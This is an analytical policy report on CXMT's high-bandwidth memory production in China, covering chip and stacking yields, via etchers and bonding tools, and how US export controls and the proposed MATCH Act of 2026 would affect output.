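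One reason CXMT doesn't move more wafers to HBM is that it would give up very profitable sales of ordinary DRAM for a product that earns little at its yields. Ordinary DRAM is so scarce worldwide that CXMT had an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, with almost no sales of HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM also gives it more than three times as many bits to sell as a wafer of HBM. The prospectus for its July 2026 share listing sets out 29.5 billion yuan of spending on DRAM lines and research and does not mention HBM.

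Wang and colleagues still forecast rapid growth because they expect the Chinese government to push for it, so their figures for 2027 and 2028 are partly a guess about politics. Some evidence supports that guess. Tom's Hardware reports that CXMT is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, at a cost of at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion), and aims to have it ready by the end of 2026. The plant will have capacity for about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit were a stack, a year's output would be enough for only 45,000 Ascend 910Cs, which is very little for $2.5 billion. If a unit is a wafer, the plant's capacity almost exactly matches SemiAnalysis's forecast for December.

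The other reason is yield. Three accounts from 2026 give similar figures:

| Source | Product | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, June | HBM3, 8 layers | About 35% for the chips and 70% for stacking, or 25% overall |
| Chosun, a Korean newspaper, September | HBM3, 8 layers | 25–30% at first, 18–21% after final tests |
| Reuters, October | HBM3E | 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix |

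The Chosun figures come from a Russian news report, *80% брака. Китайцы сами освоили выпуск передовой памяти HBM3* (2026), and the Reuters figures come from The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. The accounts may not be independent, since analysts and reporters in this field talk to many of the same people. They also differ on where one stage ends and the next begins, but none of the accounts gives an overall yield above 30%.

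In spring 2025, Wang's *Mapping China's HBM Advances* expected CXMT to begin mass production of HBM3 in the first half of 2026, and cited a Korean brokerage that expected HBM3E in 2027. CXMT has roughly kept to that timetable for starting production, but it has not made either product well. In June it was still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 steadily. In October it planned to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, and The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that small quantities are already in production. One of Reuters' sources said that the HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests. The line throws away at least 70% of its output, so no company with another source of memory would want to buy from it. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese designers of AI processors have no better source.

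### From a wafer to a stack

These yields make it possible to estimate how much memory a wafer provides. CXMT can test the chips before it stacks them, so a bad chip costs only itself, while a failure in stacking wastes all the chips in the stack:

stacks per wafer = candidate chips × chip yield ÷ chips per stack × stacking yield

CXMT has not published the size of its HBM chip, so the number that fit on a wafer has to be assumed. At SemiAnalysis's density figure for SK Hynix's HBM3, a 16-gigabit chip would cover 100 square millimetres, and about 640 would fit. CXMT's chip is probably larger. If it covers 115 square millimetres, about 550 would fit.

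With 550 candidate chips per wafer, SemiAnalysis's yields and eight chips per stack, each wafer would produce about 17 stacks (550 × 0.35 ÷ 8 × 0.70). A line that processes 10,000 wafers a month would make about 2 million stacks a year. At SK Hynix's overall yield of 70%, each wafer would produce about 48 stacks, and the line would make nearly 6 million a year. Matching that yield could therefore almost triple CXMT's output without new machines.

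The same arithmetic helps in comparing forecasts for 2026, which at first look contradictory:

| Source | Published | Forecast for 2026 | Processors it would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | About 2 million stacks from CXMT | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs |
| AI Frontiers | February 2026 | 7 million "dies" from all Chinese makers | About 600,000 with eight stacks each |
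| Epoch AI | 2026 | About 1 million stacks in finished Huawei processors | 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with four stacks each |

AI Frontiers writes "dies" but must mean stacks, because 600,000 processors need 6.9 million stacks if each processor uses eight and 70% of processors survive packaging. Seven million individual dies would make fewer than 900,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 processors.

If the AI Frontiers figure counts stacks, it looks too high. At 17 stacks per wafer, CXMT would have needed to process about 35,000 wafers a month throughout 2026, more than SemiAnalysis expects it to reach even in December. At SK Hynix's yield, it would have needed only about 12,000, so the forecast would be reasonable for a factory that already made HBM well.

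Epoch AI's estimate is close to the worked example. Thirty thousand wafers a month would be 360,000 a year, which the two timing assumptions reduce to about 90,000. At seventeen 16 GB stacks per wafer, or about 270 GB, those wafers would provide about 24 million GB. Huawei's share, including XMC's output, would be about 21 million GB, but 240,000 of the smaller 950DTs would need 23 million GB even before packaging losses, so Epoch AI's estimate is, if anything, slightly high.

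### The scarcest step

HBM passes through several stages in turn, and the slowest one sets the pace for the whole line. If yields stay the same, CXMT's monthly output is roughly:

stacks = 17 × the smallest of (DRAM wafers set aside for HBM, wafers it can give vias, wafers' worth of chips it can stack)

The slowest stage of production limits CXMT's HBM output, so removing capacity at any other stage reduces output only if that stage then becomes the slowest. If CXMT had several via etchers that each stood idle half the time, losing one would have little effect, even though the company can't make HBM without any.

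The main evidence that CXMT has spare capacity for making through-silicon vias is a forecast by Patel and colleagues, in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, that its capacity would match Micron's by the end of 2025. Micron had 18% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while CXMT supplied about 1% of HBM wafers in 2025. If the forecast was right, CXMT was using only a small part of its capacity.

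But SemiAnalysis wrote a month later that CXMT had not yet built out the tooling it needed to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Perhaps CXMT had bought the machines but not yet installed them. Or the first forecast may have been wrong, and CXMT may have processed few HBM wafers in 2025 because it could make vias in only a few. Wang and colleagues attribute the low number of wafers to yields and to the profits on ordinary DRAM, which makes spare via capacity more likely.

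A surplus in 2026 may not last. Suppose that CXMT can give vias to 60,000 wafers a month and that an effective control would cut this to 40,000. Both numbers are only for illustration. The wafer figures are SemiAnalysis's, and yields stay at their present level:

| Year-end | HBM wafers a month | Output with via capacity of 60,000 | Output with via capacity of 40,000 | Stacks lost, at a yearly rate |
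|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | None |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | None |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 55,000 | 40,000 | 3 million |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 4 million |

The same control does not reduce CXMT's output of high-bandwidth memory for two years, then reduces it by enough to supply half a million Ascend 910Cs a year. If yields double in the meantime, the loss doubles too. A factory has to order, install and adjust its machines well before it needs them. To limit output in 2028, a control therefore has to stop deliveries in 2026 and 2027, even though someone judging it by CXMT's output in 2026 would conclude that it had failed.

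This answers those who would drop the control because China can already make vias, but only if CXMT cannot get more machines. By the earlier estimate, six etching systems could handle 100,000 wafers a month. AMEC could surely build six, and Japanese firms could also supply them. Patel and colleagues report that CXMT can still buy leading via tools from Japan, and Epoch AI lists Tokyo Electron's via etchers as uncontrolled. McGuire's view that allied rules largely match the American country-wide list seems not to hold for this machine. Because CXMT needs so few etchers, each one is valuable, as the opening argument says, but the control is also easy to defeat. The losses in the table are what might result from a complete cutoff, which does not exist today.

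It is also unclear how much a lost stack of HBM will matter in 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM over the Chinese supply available to Huawei to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte of memory should grow from about threefold to ninefold, so the weakness of Huawei's processors will account for more of the gap. Epoch AI assumes that memory will still limit how many processors Huawei can make, but says that packaging or logic might run short first.

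### Whether bad vias cause the bad yields

Via tools could also affect CXMT's output through yield, and much sooner than through capacity. If the holes or the copper in them are poorly made, chips fail, even when half the machines are idle. A drop in chip yield from 35% to 30% would immediately reduce output by a seventh, whatever the production volume.

According to the Chosun report, forming the vias is one of CXMT's most difficult steps, and each HBM chip has about 3,000 of them. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, a Turkish account of the same report, adds that CXMT has trouble aligning and joining the layers. Patel and colleagues consider via layout one of the main differences between HBM makers.

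Wang and colleagues instead attribute the poor chip yield to the larger size of HBM chips and the stricter requirements on their memory cells. They call stacking the major obstacle and mention cracking, warping and faulty bonds. In spring 2025, Wang had suggested that vias and bonding might be less difficult for Chinese firms than the DRAM itself.

Failed vias are unlikely to explain all of CXMT's yield losses. If they were the only cause, and a single one ruined a chip, a yield of 35% would mean that about one via in 2,900 fails. That would be a very high failure rate for a company that has been making HBM since 2024, and spare vias would keep many of the affected chips working. The large size of the chips and the immaturity of CXMT's DRAM process can explain many failures on their own.

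Problems with vias may have causes other than the etcher. A void in the copper comes from the filling step, and an overloaded power line comes from the design. These reports also do not identify who made the machines that cut CXMT's vias. If most of those machines came from American and Japanese firms, CXMT is getting poor results with good tools because it lacks experience. American engineers who had worked in CXMT's factories could have supplied some of that experience, but Wang reports that their employers told them to leave as the controls tightened. Losing their help may have hurt yield more than any restriction on new etchers.

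CXMT's HBM3 has memory cells small enough to count as advanced DRAM under BIS's rules. The analysis firm TechInsights measured the smallest half-pitch of its process at 14.8 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. A count of 3,000 vias would put the chips almost exactly on BIS's line for advanced DRAM, but the count hardly matters because the cells already qualify. American firms therefore need a licence to supply CXMT's HBM factories with or without the separate entry for via etchers, and whether Japan keeps selling matters much more to CXMT.

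### The other Chinese memory makers

XMC is the only other Chinese firm in Epoch AI's estimate, which puts XMC's output at a tenth of CXMT's. XMC has been building an HBM line that can process 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, which fits that proportion, but as of November 2026 Tom's Hardware had found no confirmed production. If XMC makes nothing in 2026, Huawei can make about 28,000 fewer of the 240,000 processors that use Chinese HBM. The NAND maker YMTC controlled XMC until July.

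YMTC doesn't appear to make HBM. It runs about 5,000 wafers a month of ordinary DRAM for research and testing, and plans to use roughly half of its third factory, which is due to open in late 2026 or 2027, for DRAM. YMTC would have to succeed at ordinary DRAM before it could make much HBM, so it is unlikely to ease the shortage before 2028.

Via controls may matter more for factories that use older processes. Fujian Jinhua makes 40,000–50,000 wafers of 25 nm DRAM a month, and about 90% goes to Huawei. SwaySure, a Shenzhen company reportedly backed by Huawei, is building a 28 nm line. If either firm started making HBM, its individual chips might meet BIS's definition of advanced DRAM only because of their vias. Epoch AI thinks both firms may have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030, but Jim Handy, an analyst at Objective Analysis, doubts that a 28 nm line could make HBM at all.

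Huawei is designing a custom HBM that bonds five wafers copper to copper, in place of the usual vias and solder bumps. It will present the design in February 2027, with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, according to unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026). Signals still have to cross the silicon of the middle wafers, so the design may still need some vias. Huawei has published no capacity, yield or production date. If the design ever reaches production, output will depend much more on how accurately China can bond wafers than on how well it can etch them.

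## Bonding tools, which stack the memory and were left uncontrolled

Making high-bandwidth memory (HBM) requires both a via etcher and a bonder, the machine that joins the chips into a stack. Both do coarse work, and the connections a bonder joins are tens of micrometres apart. In December 2024 BIS put a country-wide control on the etcher but not the bonder. A newer kind of bonder, which joins copper directly to copper, is far more precise, but memory makers do not yet use it to mass-produce HBM. If Washington controlled only newer tools, it would restrict this bonder but not the older kind that China needs to make HBM now.

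### Solder, with a film or a moulded filling

Memory makers join the chips by melting tiny solder bumps between them. They use two methods, which differ in when the solder melts and what fills the space around the bumps.

Samsung and Micron use thermocompression with a film. A thermocompression bonder picks up a chip with the film beneath it, lines it up, and presses it down while heating it, so that the solder melts and the film fills the gap. The pressure keeps thin chips flat but can damage the bumps, and heating each layer separately is slow. The film also conducts heat poorly, which matters because DRAM tolerates heat badly. Patel and colleagues report that HBM is the most common cause of failure in AI processors.

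SK Hynix uses mass reflow with a moulded filling. It places all the chips, melts all the solder in a single heating step and then fills the gaps with a moulding compound. This is faster, and the compound carries heat away better than the film. Because nothing presses hard on the bumps, SK Hynix can also add dummy bumps that only conduct heat. But thin chips warp more easily without pressure. According to Zakaria, SK Hynix solved this by adding a temporary bonding step, which probably explains why it still buys thermocompression bonders.

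Most of those bonders come from Hanmi, which has 71% of the market for HBM bonders, according to *HBM封裝技術轉向！三星、SK海力士同步決定* (莊, 2026). In April 2025, after SK Hynix ordered machines from a rival, Hanwha, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK Hynix's factories, according to Patel and colleagues. Within months, perhaps weeks, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products without those engineers. Hanwha's machines had not arrived, and bonders from another supplier, ASMPT, did not work for twelve-layer HBM3E. The engineers returned after SK Hynix placed a new order with Hanmi.

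So the world's leading HBM maker could not quickly replace a bonding machine that works at the scale of micrometres. China might find it no easier, although the machine is older and coarser than many that BIS controls.

### Copper to copper

Hybrid bonding joins copper directly to copper, without solder. The factory polishes two surfaces, each with copper pads set in an insulating oxide, and brings them together so the oxide sticks. It then heats them to 200–300 °C, and the copper expands and joins. According to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), the height of the polished surface can vary by only about 0.2 nm, roughly the width of an atom.

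The main benefit for memory is the height saved. Each layer in a sixteen-layer HBM4 stack has about 45 micrometres. If the gap for the bumps took up 10 of those, removing it would make room for about five more layers. Heat also escapes more easily without a filling between the chips, although Samsung and SK Hynix have since found ways to build heat-conducting parts into ordinary stacks.

Yield is the weak point, and it depends on the bonding method. Wafer-to-wafer bonding, which joins whole wafers and then cuts them up, is fast and accurate, but it joins bad chips to good ones. At CXMT's chip yield of about 35%, only 0.5% of five-layer stacks would contain no bad chip (0.35⁵). Even at 85–90%, which Wang and colleagues give as a mature yield for ordinary DRAM of CXMT's generation, the share would be 44–59%. Huawei's planned five-wafer HBM faces this problem, though spare circuits could rescue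 some stacks.

Die-to-wafer bonding places tested chips one at a time, which suits HBM better but takes longer. The Dutch firm Besi has about 70% of the market for hybrid bonders. Besi and Applied Materials sell a combined system that places about 1,600 chips an hour. At CXMT's present yield, its 30,000 HBM wafers a month would contain about 5.8 million good chips. Five of these systems running nonstop, or ten running half the time, could stack them all. SK Hynix's first order for a production system was worth about $15 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). As with via etchers, a memory maker needs so few machines that a control would fail if even a few got through.

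### Where bonders stand in American law

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not add bonders to its strict list, 3B001, or to the milder lists it created then, 3B993 and 3B994. Some assembly machines are on 3B991, a mild list that also covers wafer grinders. One entry there covers bonders for "hybrid integrated circuits". That term is an old name for circuits assembled from separate parts on one base and is unrelated to hybrid bonding. Another entry covers machines that make several bonds in one operation, which might include thermocompression bonders.

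Being on 3B991 can still matter if the buyer is a listed company or, since January 2025, any Chinese factory that makes advanced DRAM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updates on Semiconductor Controls* shows that a 3B991 machine sold to one of these buyers needs an American licence if a Singaporean company ships it from Singapore, but not if it comes from the Netherlands or South Korea. Besi and Hanmi can therefore ship bonders from their home countries without an American licence.

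The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* still contains the 2023 exclusion for assembly and packaging, which benefits American firms. The exclusion does not apply if stacking changes a chip's technology level, and whether it does is debatable. A DRAM chip with more than 3,000 vias already counts as advanced before it is stacked, which suggests that stacking does not change its level. But BIS measures memory density over the whole stack, so stacking can make older chips count as advanced. BIS invites sellers who are unsure to ask for an opinion.

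The control on advanced factories is even harder to apply when a separate company does the packaging. Wang and colleagues describe two packaging companies beside CXMT's factory in Hefei, one of which gets over 99% of its revenue from CXMT. Bonders at these companies could stack CXMT's chips as well as bonders in CXMT's own factory. The Entity List does restrict American sales to XMC and its packaging partner SJSemi.

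Little has changed since. Zakaria wrote in late 2025 that export controls did not restrict HBM bonders, and in June 2026 Wang and colleagues still described packaging as facing fewer controls than chipmaking. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would bar some tools from all of China. But the summary in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from the Office of Rep. Baumgartner, names only immersion scanners and cryogenic etchers.

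### How much CXMT loses in stacking

Wang and colleagues call stacking CXMT's major obstacle and say that the company has even more trouble with twelve layers than with eight. But their yield estimates, 35% for the chips and 70% for stacking, suggest that the chips are the bigger problem at eight layers. Eliminating stacking losses would raise CXMT's output by 43%, while eliminating bad chips would nearly triple it.

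However, stacking losses grow with the number of layers. A 70% yield over eight joining steps means each step succeeds about 95.6% of the time. At that rate, about 59% of twelve-layer stacks and 49% of sixteen-layer stacks would work. The true figures would probably be lower, because taller stacks need thinner chips. Stacking could become CXMT's main source of loss as its chips improve and its stacks get taller.

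Wang and colleagues attribute CXMT's stacking problems to limited know-how and experience, and note that even the leading memory makers crack chips in twelve-layer HBM4. The problems therefore don't show that CXMT lacks good bonders. Materials may be another cause. Zakaria reports that CXMT is adopting mass reflow, which depends heavily on the moulding compound. SK Hynix spent years developing its compound with NAMICS, a Japanese company that supplies it exclusively. CXMT may be using a Chinese supplier, Huahai Chengke, but Zakaria could not confirm this. Any supplier would have to adapt the compound to CXMT's process, which could also take years.

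These explanations fit American export rules better than a shortage of machines does, since the rules have not stopped CXMT from buying Hanmi's bonders. A ban would not remove the cause of CXMT's present losses, but it could slow its growth, since the company will need more bonders as its HBM production expands. If CXMT switched to Chinese bonders, it would have to relearn part of the process on unfamiliar machines. New local equipment is likely to slow the improvement in yield, especially if factories also lack good inspection tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* (2026).

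Such a ban would depend on South Korea unless BIS imposed it by adding thermocompression bonders to its strict list. Machines on that list already need an American licence when they leave South Korea for China. But this would take sales from an ally's company to protect a lead that is mostly South Korean, and BIS would have to distinguish HBM bonders from those for ordinary packaging. SK Hynix's experience suggests that a ban on servicing would work faster.

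### Whether to control hybrid bonding early

Grunewald and Akula, writing in AI Frontiers, want Washington to look further ahead. They expect hybrid bonding to be critical for future generations of HBM and propose considering controls on three kinds of tool before China depends on them:

- hybrid bonders;
- machines that measure how well one layer of chips lines up with another;
- plasma dicing machines, which separate chips by etching between them instead of sawing.

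The case for controlling hybrid bonders early starts with what happened in 2024, when Chinese companies stockpiled memory and machines during the nine months that American officials were signalling controls on HBM. Few memory makers have bought hybrid bonders for production yet, so China probably has few suitable ones in stock. A ban now would also cost toolmakers little revenue from HBM. Once hybrid bonding becomes necessary, Chinese factories will have a strong reason to buy ahead of a ban, and Chinese toolmakers may have had years to study the foreign machines.

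The trouble is that nobody knows when that will be. 이 (2026), in *SK hynix advances next-generation HBM*, relays a forecast from Counterpoint Research that SK Hynix will adopt hybrid bonding with HBM5 around 2029. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that cost and the difficulty of controlling the process threaten even that date. The expected starting point has moved repeatedly:

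| Source | Published | When HBM would adopt hybrid bonding |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | August 2025 | HBM4E, after earlier talk of HBM4 |
| 이 | April 2026 | HBM5, around 2029 |
| 莊 | July 2026 | HBM4E at the earliest, but HBM5E more likely |
| Tom's Hardware | August 2026 | HBM5 at the earliest |
| Chiang | August 2026 | HBM5, with a risk of further delay |

One reason is that the industry keeps allowing taller memory stacks, so memory makers can add layers without giving up solder bumps. JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards, raised the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres for HBM4. 莊 reports a further rise to 1,000, but an SK Hynix executive still described 775 as the limit in August 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports discussions of 825–900.

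AI Frontiers puts CXMT's next HBM three to four years behind the leaders'. If that gap holds and the leaders adopt hybrid bonding in 2029–2030, CXMT would need it in about 2032–2034. A 2027 ban on hybrid bonding tools would therefore give Chinese toolmakers at least five years to develop a replacement before the ban affected CXMT.

Chinese toolmakers have already started making bonding tools. 莊 reports that Piotech's wafer-to-wafer bonding is in mass production and that Naura launched a die-to-wafer bonder in 2026. Another Chinese firm, Maxwell, has reportedly developed a hybrid bonder for HBM, though Tom's Hardware found no sign of how ready it was for mass production. As with AMEC's via etchers, the existence of a machine is weak evidence about its yield. But Chinese toolmakers appear to be strongest in wafer-to-wafer bonding, which Huawei's early design needs, and are probably weaker in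 die-to-wafer bonding, which CXMT can do without for years.

Washington would also need help from the Dutch government. Washington could stop Applied Materials from selling its part of the combined system, but Besi, a Dutch company, also sells its own bonders. AMD, Intel and TSMC already use hybrid bonding for logic chips, so a country-wide control would affect more than memory.

Alignment measurement tools are a better candidate. According to Fuller, Chinese firms are weak in inspection and measurement, while American companies are strong in both. BIS already restricts some tools that measure how well the layers printed by a scanner line up, but only those accurate to 0.5 nm or better. Besi wants its next bonders to place chips to within 50 nm, so a tool that checks their alignment could be much less accurate and fall outside the control. Unlike a ban on hybrid bonders, a control on tools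 for inspecting stacks could also affect CXMT now, if BIS included tools that check solder bumps and joints. CXMT needs to find out why its stacks fail, and good measurement is one of the main ways to do that.

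## CXMT's missing listing and the MATCH Act of 2026

Controls on machines depend on officials picking the right ones. In December 2024 BIS controlled the via etcher but not the bonder, although an HBM factory needs both. The alternative is to deny a company every tool, old or new, so officials don't have to work out which ones it lacks. The US has done this, with many exceptions, to Huawei, SMIC and YMTC by putting them on the Entity List. CXMT, which makes nearly all of China's domestic HBM, is still not on the list. The MATCH Act, a bill that Congress may pass in December 2026, would cut CXMT off anyway and press allied countries to do the same.

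### Why BIS listed XMC and not CXMT

In December 2024, BIS added 140 names to the Entity List, including XMC, a small Wuhan chipmaker. XMC's HBM line is much smaller than CXMT's, so BIS would have listed CXMT first if it had been choosing by HBM output.

Japan reportedly lobbied Washington not to list CXMT. A listing would not by itself have stopped Tokyo Electron from shipping machines from Japan, because BIS exempted Japan from its rules on foreign-made tools. But a memory line needs American machines as well as Japanese ones, so without American suppliers CXMT would probably have built fewer lines and bought less from everyone, including Japanese firms. A listing would also have given Washington a reason to ask Tokyo to impose its own ban.

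American toolmakers also stood to lose sales if CXMT was listed, since it was a large customer of Applied Materials. XMC was easier to list because it was small, it worked with Huawei, and its parent at the time, YMTC, had already been on the Entity List for two years.

The missing listing matters less now, because CXMT's memory has counted as advanced DRAM since January 2025 and American firms therefore need a licence to sell anything to the factories that make it. With a listing, sellers would not have to find out what each CXMT building produces. A listing would also cover sites that make no wafers, such as the stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai, to which American firms may now be able to sell assembly machines under BIS's exclusion for packaging. But it would not restrict Japanese or Dutch sales, and it would apply only to the legal entity that BIS named.

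### The rule on subsidiaries

In September 2025 BIS published the "affiliates rule" to stop listed companies from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule extends the restrictions to any company in which listed firms own at least 50%, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026).

BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a US-China trade truce. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, says that Beijing in return suspended its new controls on rare earths, issued general licences for several critical minerals, and restored trade from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, which makes older chips for cars.

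The one-year suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the rule did not take effect. The two governments had agreed in September to extend the truce until January 10, 2027, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to the same date.

The rule would not restrict CXMT, because CXMT is not listed. It also might not cover the factories in Huawei's network, because it would cover an unlisted start-up such as Pengjin only if listed firms held at least half of its shares.

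The suspension showed Congress that an administration can trade away a control soon after writing it. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that BIS tightened its chip controls every year under President Biden but has not substantively updated the tool controls under President Trump. The MATCH Act would write the main controls into statute, so a president could not suspend them in exchange for rare earths.

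### What the allied exemptions let through

The exempted allies have kept looser controls than the United States. Japan still allows exports of via-etching tools to advanced Chinese factories. Japan and the Netherlands also let Tokyo Electron and ASML maintain machines there, ChinaTalk reports, while American rules bar Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from doing so.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers sold $9.5 billion of equipment to Chinese state-owned enterprises in 2022 and $26.2 billion in 2024. The MATCH Act's sponsors cite these figures as evidence that allied firms are taking sales American firms have lost, but the evidence is weak because the totals include American suppliers' sales and Chinese factories were stockpiling equipment from all suppliers in those years.

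The Dutch record on scanners is better evidence. In September 2024 ASML told shareholders that the Dutch government would take over licensing of two immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and 1980i, from the American government. Amuse on X treats this as proof that patient diplomacy works, since the Dutch aligned their rules without any statute. But Chinese factories imported about as many immersion scanners in 2025 as in 2024, because the Netherlands granted many of the licences it had begun to require. This is why the test in the MATCH Act is whether an ally's rules have the "same practical effect" as American ones, and not just whether they exist.

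### From five company names to a definition

Sponsors introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. The original version named SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*.

Later that month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version by 36 votes to 8. This text, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), replaces the five names with a definition of a "key semiconductor manufacturing facility". Any of these would count:

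- a plant in China that makes advanced chips, under the American definition in force on January 1, 2026;
- a plant belonging to SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, if American controls on users or uses restricted the company on that date;
- a plant belonging to any Chinese maker of chipmaking tools.

The committee exempted from the first category any existing plants in China that foreign companies own and operate. The three company names come from a cross-reference to an earlier defence act. CXMT's absence from the Entity List would not exempt it, because the committee specified that restrictions under the January 2025 rule, which uses via counts, are enough for the bill to apply. The bill would therefore cover every CXMT plant, including any that made only ordinary memory.

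Sponsors wanted to cover whole companies because Chinese firms could otherwise buy tools for an older plant and move them to an advanced one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains. A company-wide ban also deals with SMIC's wafer bridge, which connects two buildings and may let SMIC move wafers between them instead of tools. SMIC owns both buildings, so both would lose their supplies.

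The revised definition helps less with Huawei and Hua Hong. Their plants would count only if they made advanced chips, so BIS would again have to find out what each plant makes. The Senate's version for the defence bill, Amendment 6585, singles out plants tied to Huawei as well as SMIC and the big memory makers, according to Amuse on X.

Smaller memory makers such as Fujian Jinhua would probably come under the bill if they turned to HBM, because of the number of through-silicon vias it uses. The bill would probably not cover separate packaging companies, such as the two beside CXMT's factory in Hefei. They meet the committee's definition only if officials treat them as CXMT affiliates or decide that stacking is part of making advanced chips.

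For a key facility, the bill applies to any item that American export rules cover or could cover, not just advanced tools. This includes a foreign machine with a single chip presumed to come from American technology. Officials would apply a presumption of denial to all these items, so CXMT would lose Hanmi's bonders, Japanese via etchers, grinders and copper-plating machines, without anyone having to decide which of these it needs most.

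### Machines barred from all of China

A separate part of the bill covers what it calls "key chokepoint" equipment, wherever in China it is going. Officials would have to review the field within 90 days and identify machines and components that no Chinese firm makes in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. This test is close to the one AI Frontiers proposes and BIS applied to plasma etchers in 2015.

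Immersion scanners would easily pass this test, but the committee put them on the bill's minimum list anyway. That list covers everything in entries 3B001 and 3B002 of the Commerce Control List, plus the immersion scanners in 3B993, an entry with milder controls. The bill drops the overlay limits for those scanners, so it would no longer distinguish the 1980Di from newer models. China could no longer buy any immersion scanner without overcoming a presumption of denial, except for existing plants that foreign companies own and run.

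The original bill would also have barred cryogenic etchers from all of China. These machines chill the wafer far below freezing, which helps plasma cut very deep, narrow holes, and are used mainly to make NAND. Tom's Hardware reports that an amendment removed them. The committee's text includes no explanation for the change. The ban may have been seen as redundant, since YMTC, China's main NAND maker, would lose all its foreign tools under the bill anyway. Another possible reason is commercial pressure, because Lam Research and Tokyo Electron compete to sell these etchers. Officials could still put cryogenic etchers back on the list if they found that China could not make comparable ones.

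Tom's Hardware describes immersion lithography as the only country-wide ban left after that amendment. The committee's text is broader, because 3B001 also contains the via etcher and the machine that exposes the tips of the vias. Officials could not remove these from the minimum list, even if they found that AMEC's via etchers were as good as Lam's. The control on via tools would stay until the bill expired, five years after enactment. (ChinaTalk calls the resulting controls almost immutable, which overlooks the expiry date.)

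On October 16, 2026, the toolmakers' association SEMI and two other American trade groups warned Senate leaders that technical definitions in a statute go out of date. Via etchers are a good example, because the control thresholds for them are based on the HBM of 2024, and Chinese substitutes are closer to matching foreign etchers than foreign lithography scanners.

### What the bill would change for via tools

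The bill would hardly affect American sales of via etchers to CXMT, which already need a licence that BIS normally refuses. It would make more difference to Japanese sales and to buyers outside the memory business:

| Sale | Rules in December 2026 | Under the House committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| American via etcher to CXMT | Licence, normally refused | Licence, normally refused, for five years by statute |
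| Japanese via etcher to CXMT | Japan decides | Presumption of denial under Japanese or American rules |
| South Korean bonder to CXMT | No American licence | Presumption of denial under South Korean or American rules |
| Fast, 10:1 American via etcher to an image-sensor maker | Licence, judged case by case | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| American via etcher below the thresholds to an image-sensor maker | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
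| AMEC via etcher to CXMT | No obstacle in practice | No obstacle in practice, but AMEC would lose foreign parts |

The bill comes closest to cutting CXMT off completely, which a control on via tools must do to reduce HBM output. It also ends the case-by-case review that made the 2024 control less strict for image-sensor makers. AMEC would take some harmless sales from Western toolmakers, though HBM makers and sensor makers together buy few of these machines.

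The clause on Chinese toolmakers partly addresses the objection that AMEC's etchers can replace Western ones. Officials would have to assess components such as electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place, and the generators and matching networks that supply the radio-frequency power an etcher uses to create and steer its plasma. The American rules of 2022 already restricted many supplies to Chinese toolmakers, but McGuire complained that allied countries still let most components through. If AMEC buys such parts from Japan, the bill would make its machines harder to build just as CXMT needed more of them. But AMEC has had years to prepare, and no public evidence shows how much it still depends on foreign parts.

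### The deadline for allies

The US House of Representatives' first draft of the *MATCH Act* (2026) required officials to issue the new rules within 150 days. The committee changed this to 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension. The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), the version Representative Michael Baumgartner offered for the defence bill in June, has the same deadline. The Senate's Amendment 6585 keeps 150 days but allows up to 90 more, so its fully extended deadline equals the House's 240 days before any extension. An Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times in December reported that allies would get eight months, which matches the House version.

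During that time American officials would negotiate with Japan, the Netherlands and any other country that makes key equipment. At the deadline they would have to certify that all these countries had equivalent controls or give Congress a list of those that did not. The Commerce Department would then end each listed country's exemptions and apply American controls directly to its machines. The department could lift the controls once the country complied, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the country had weakened its rules.

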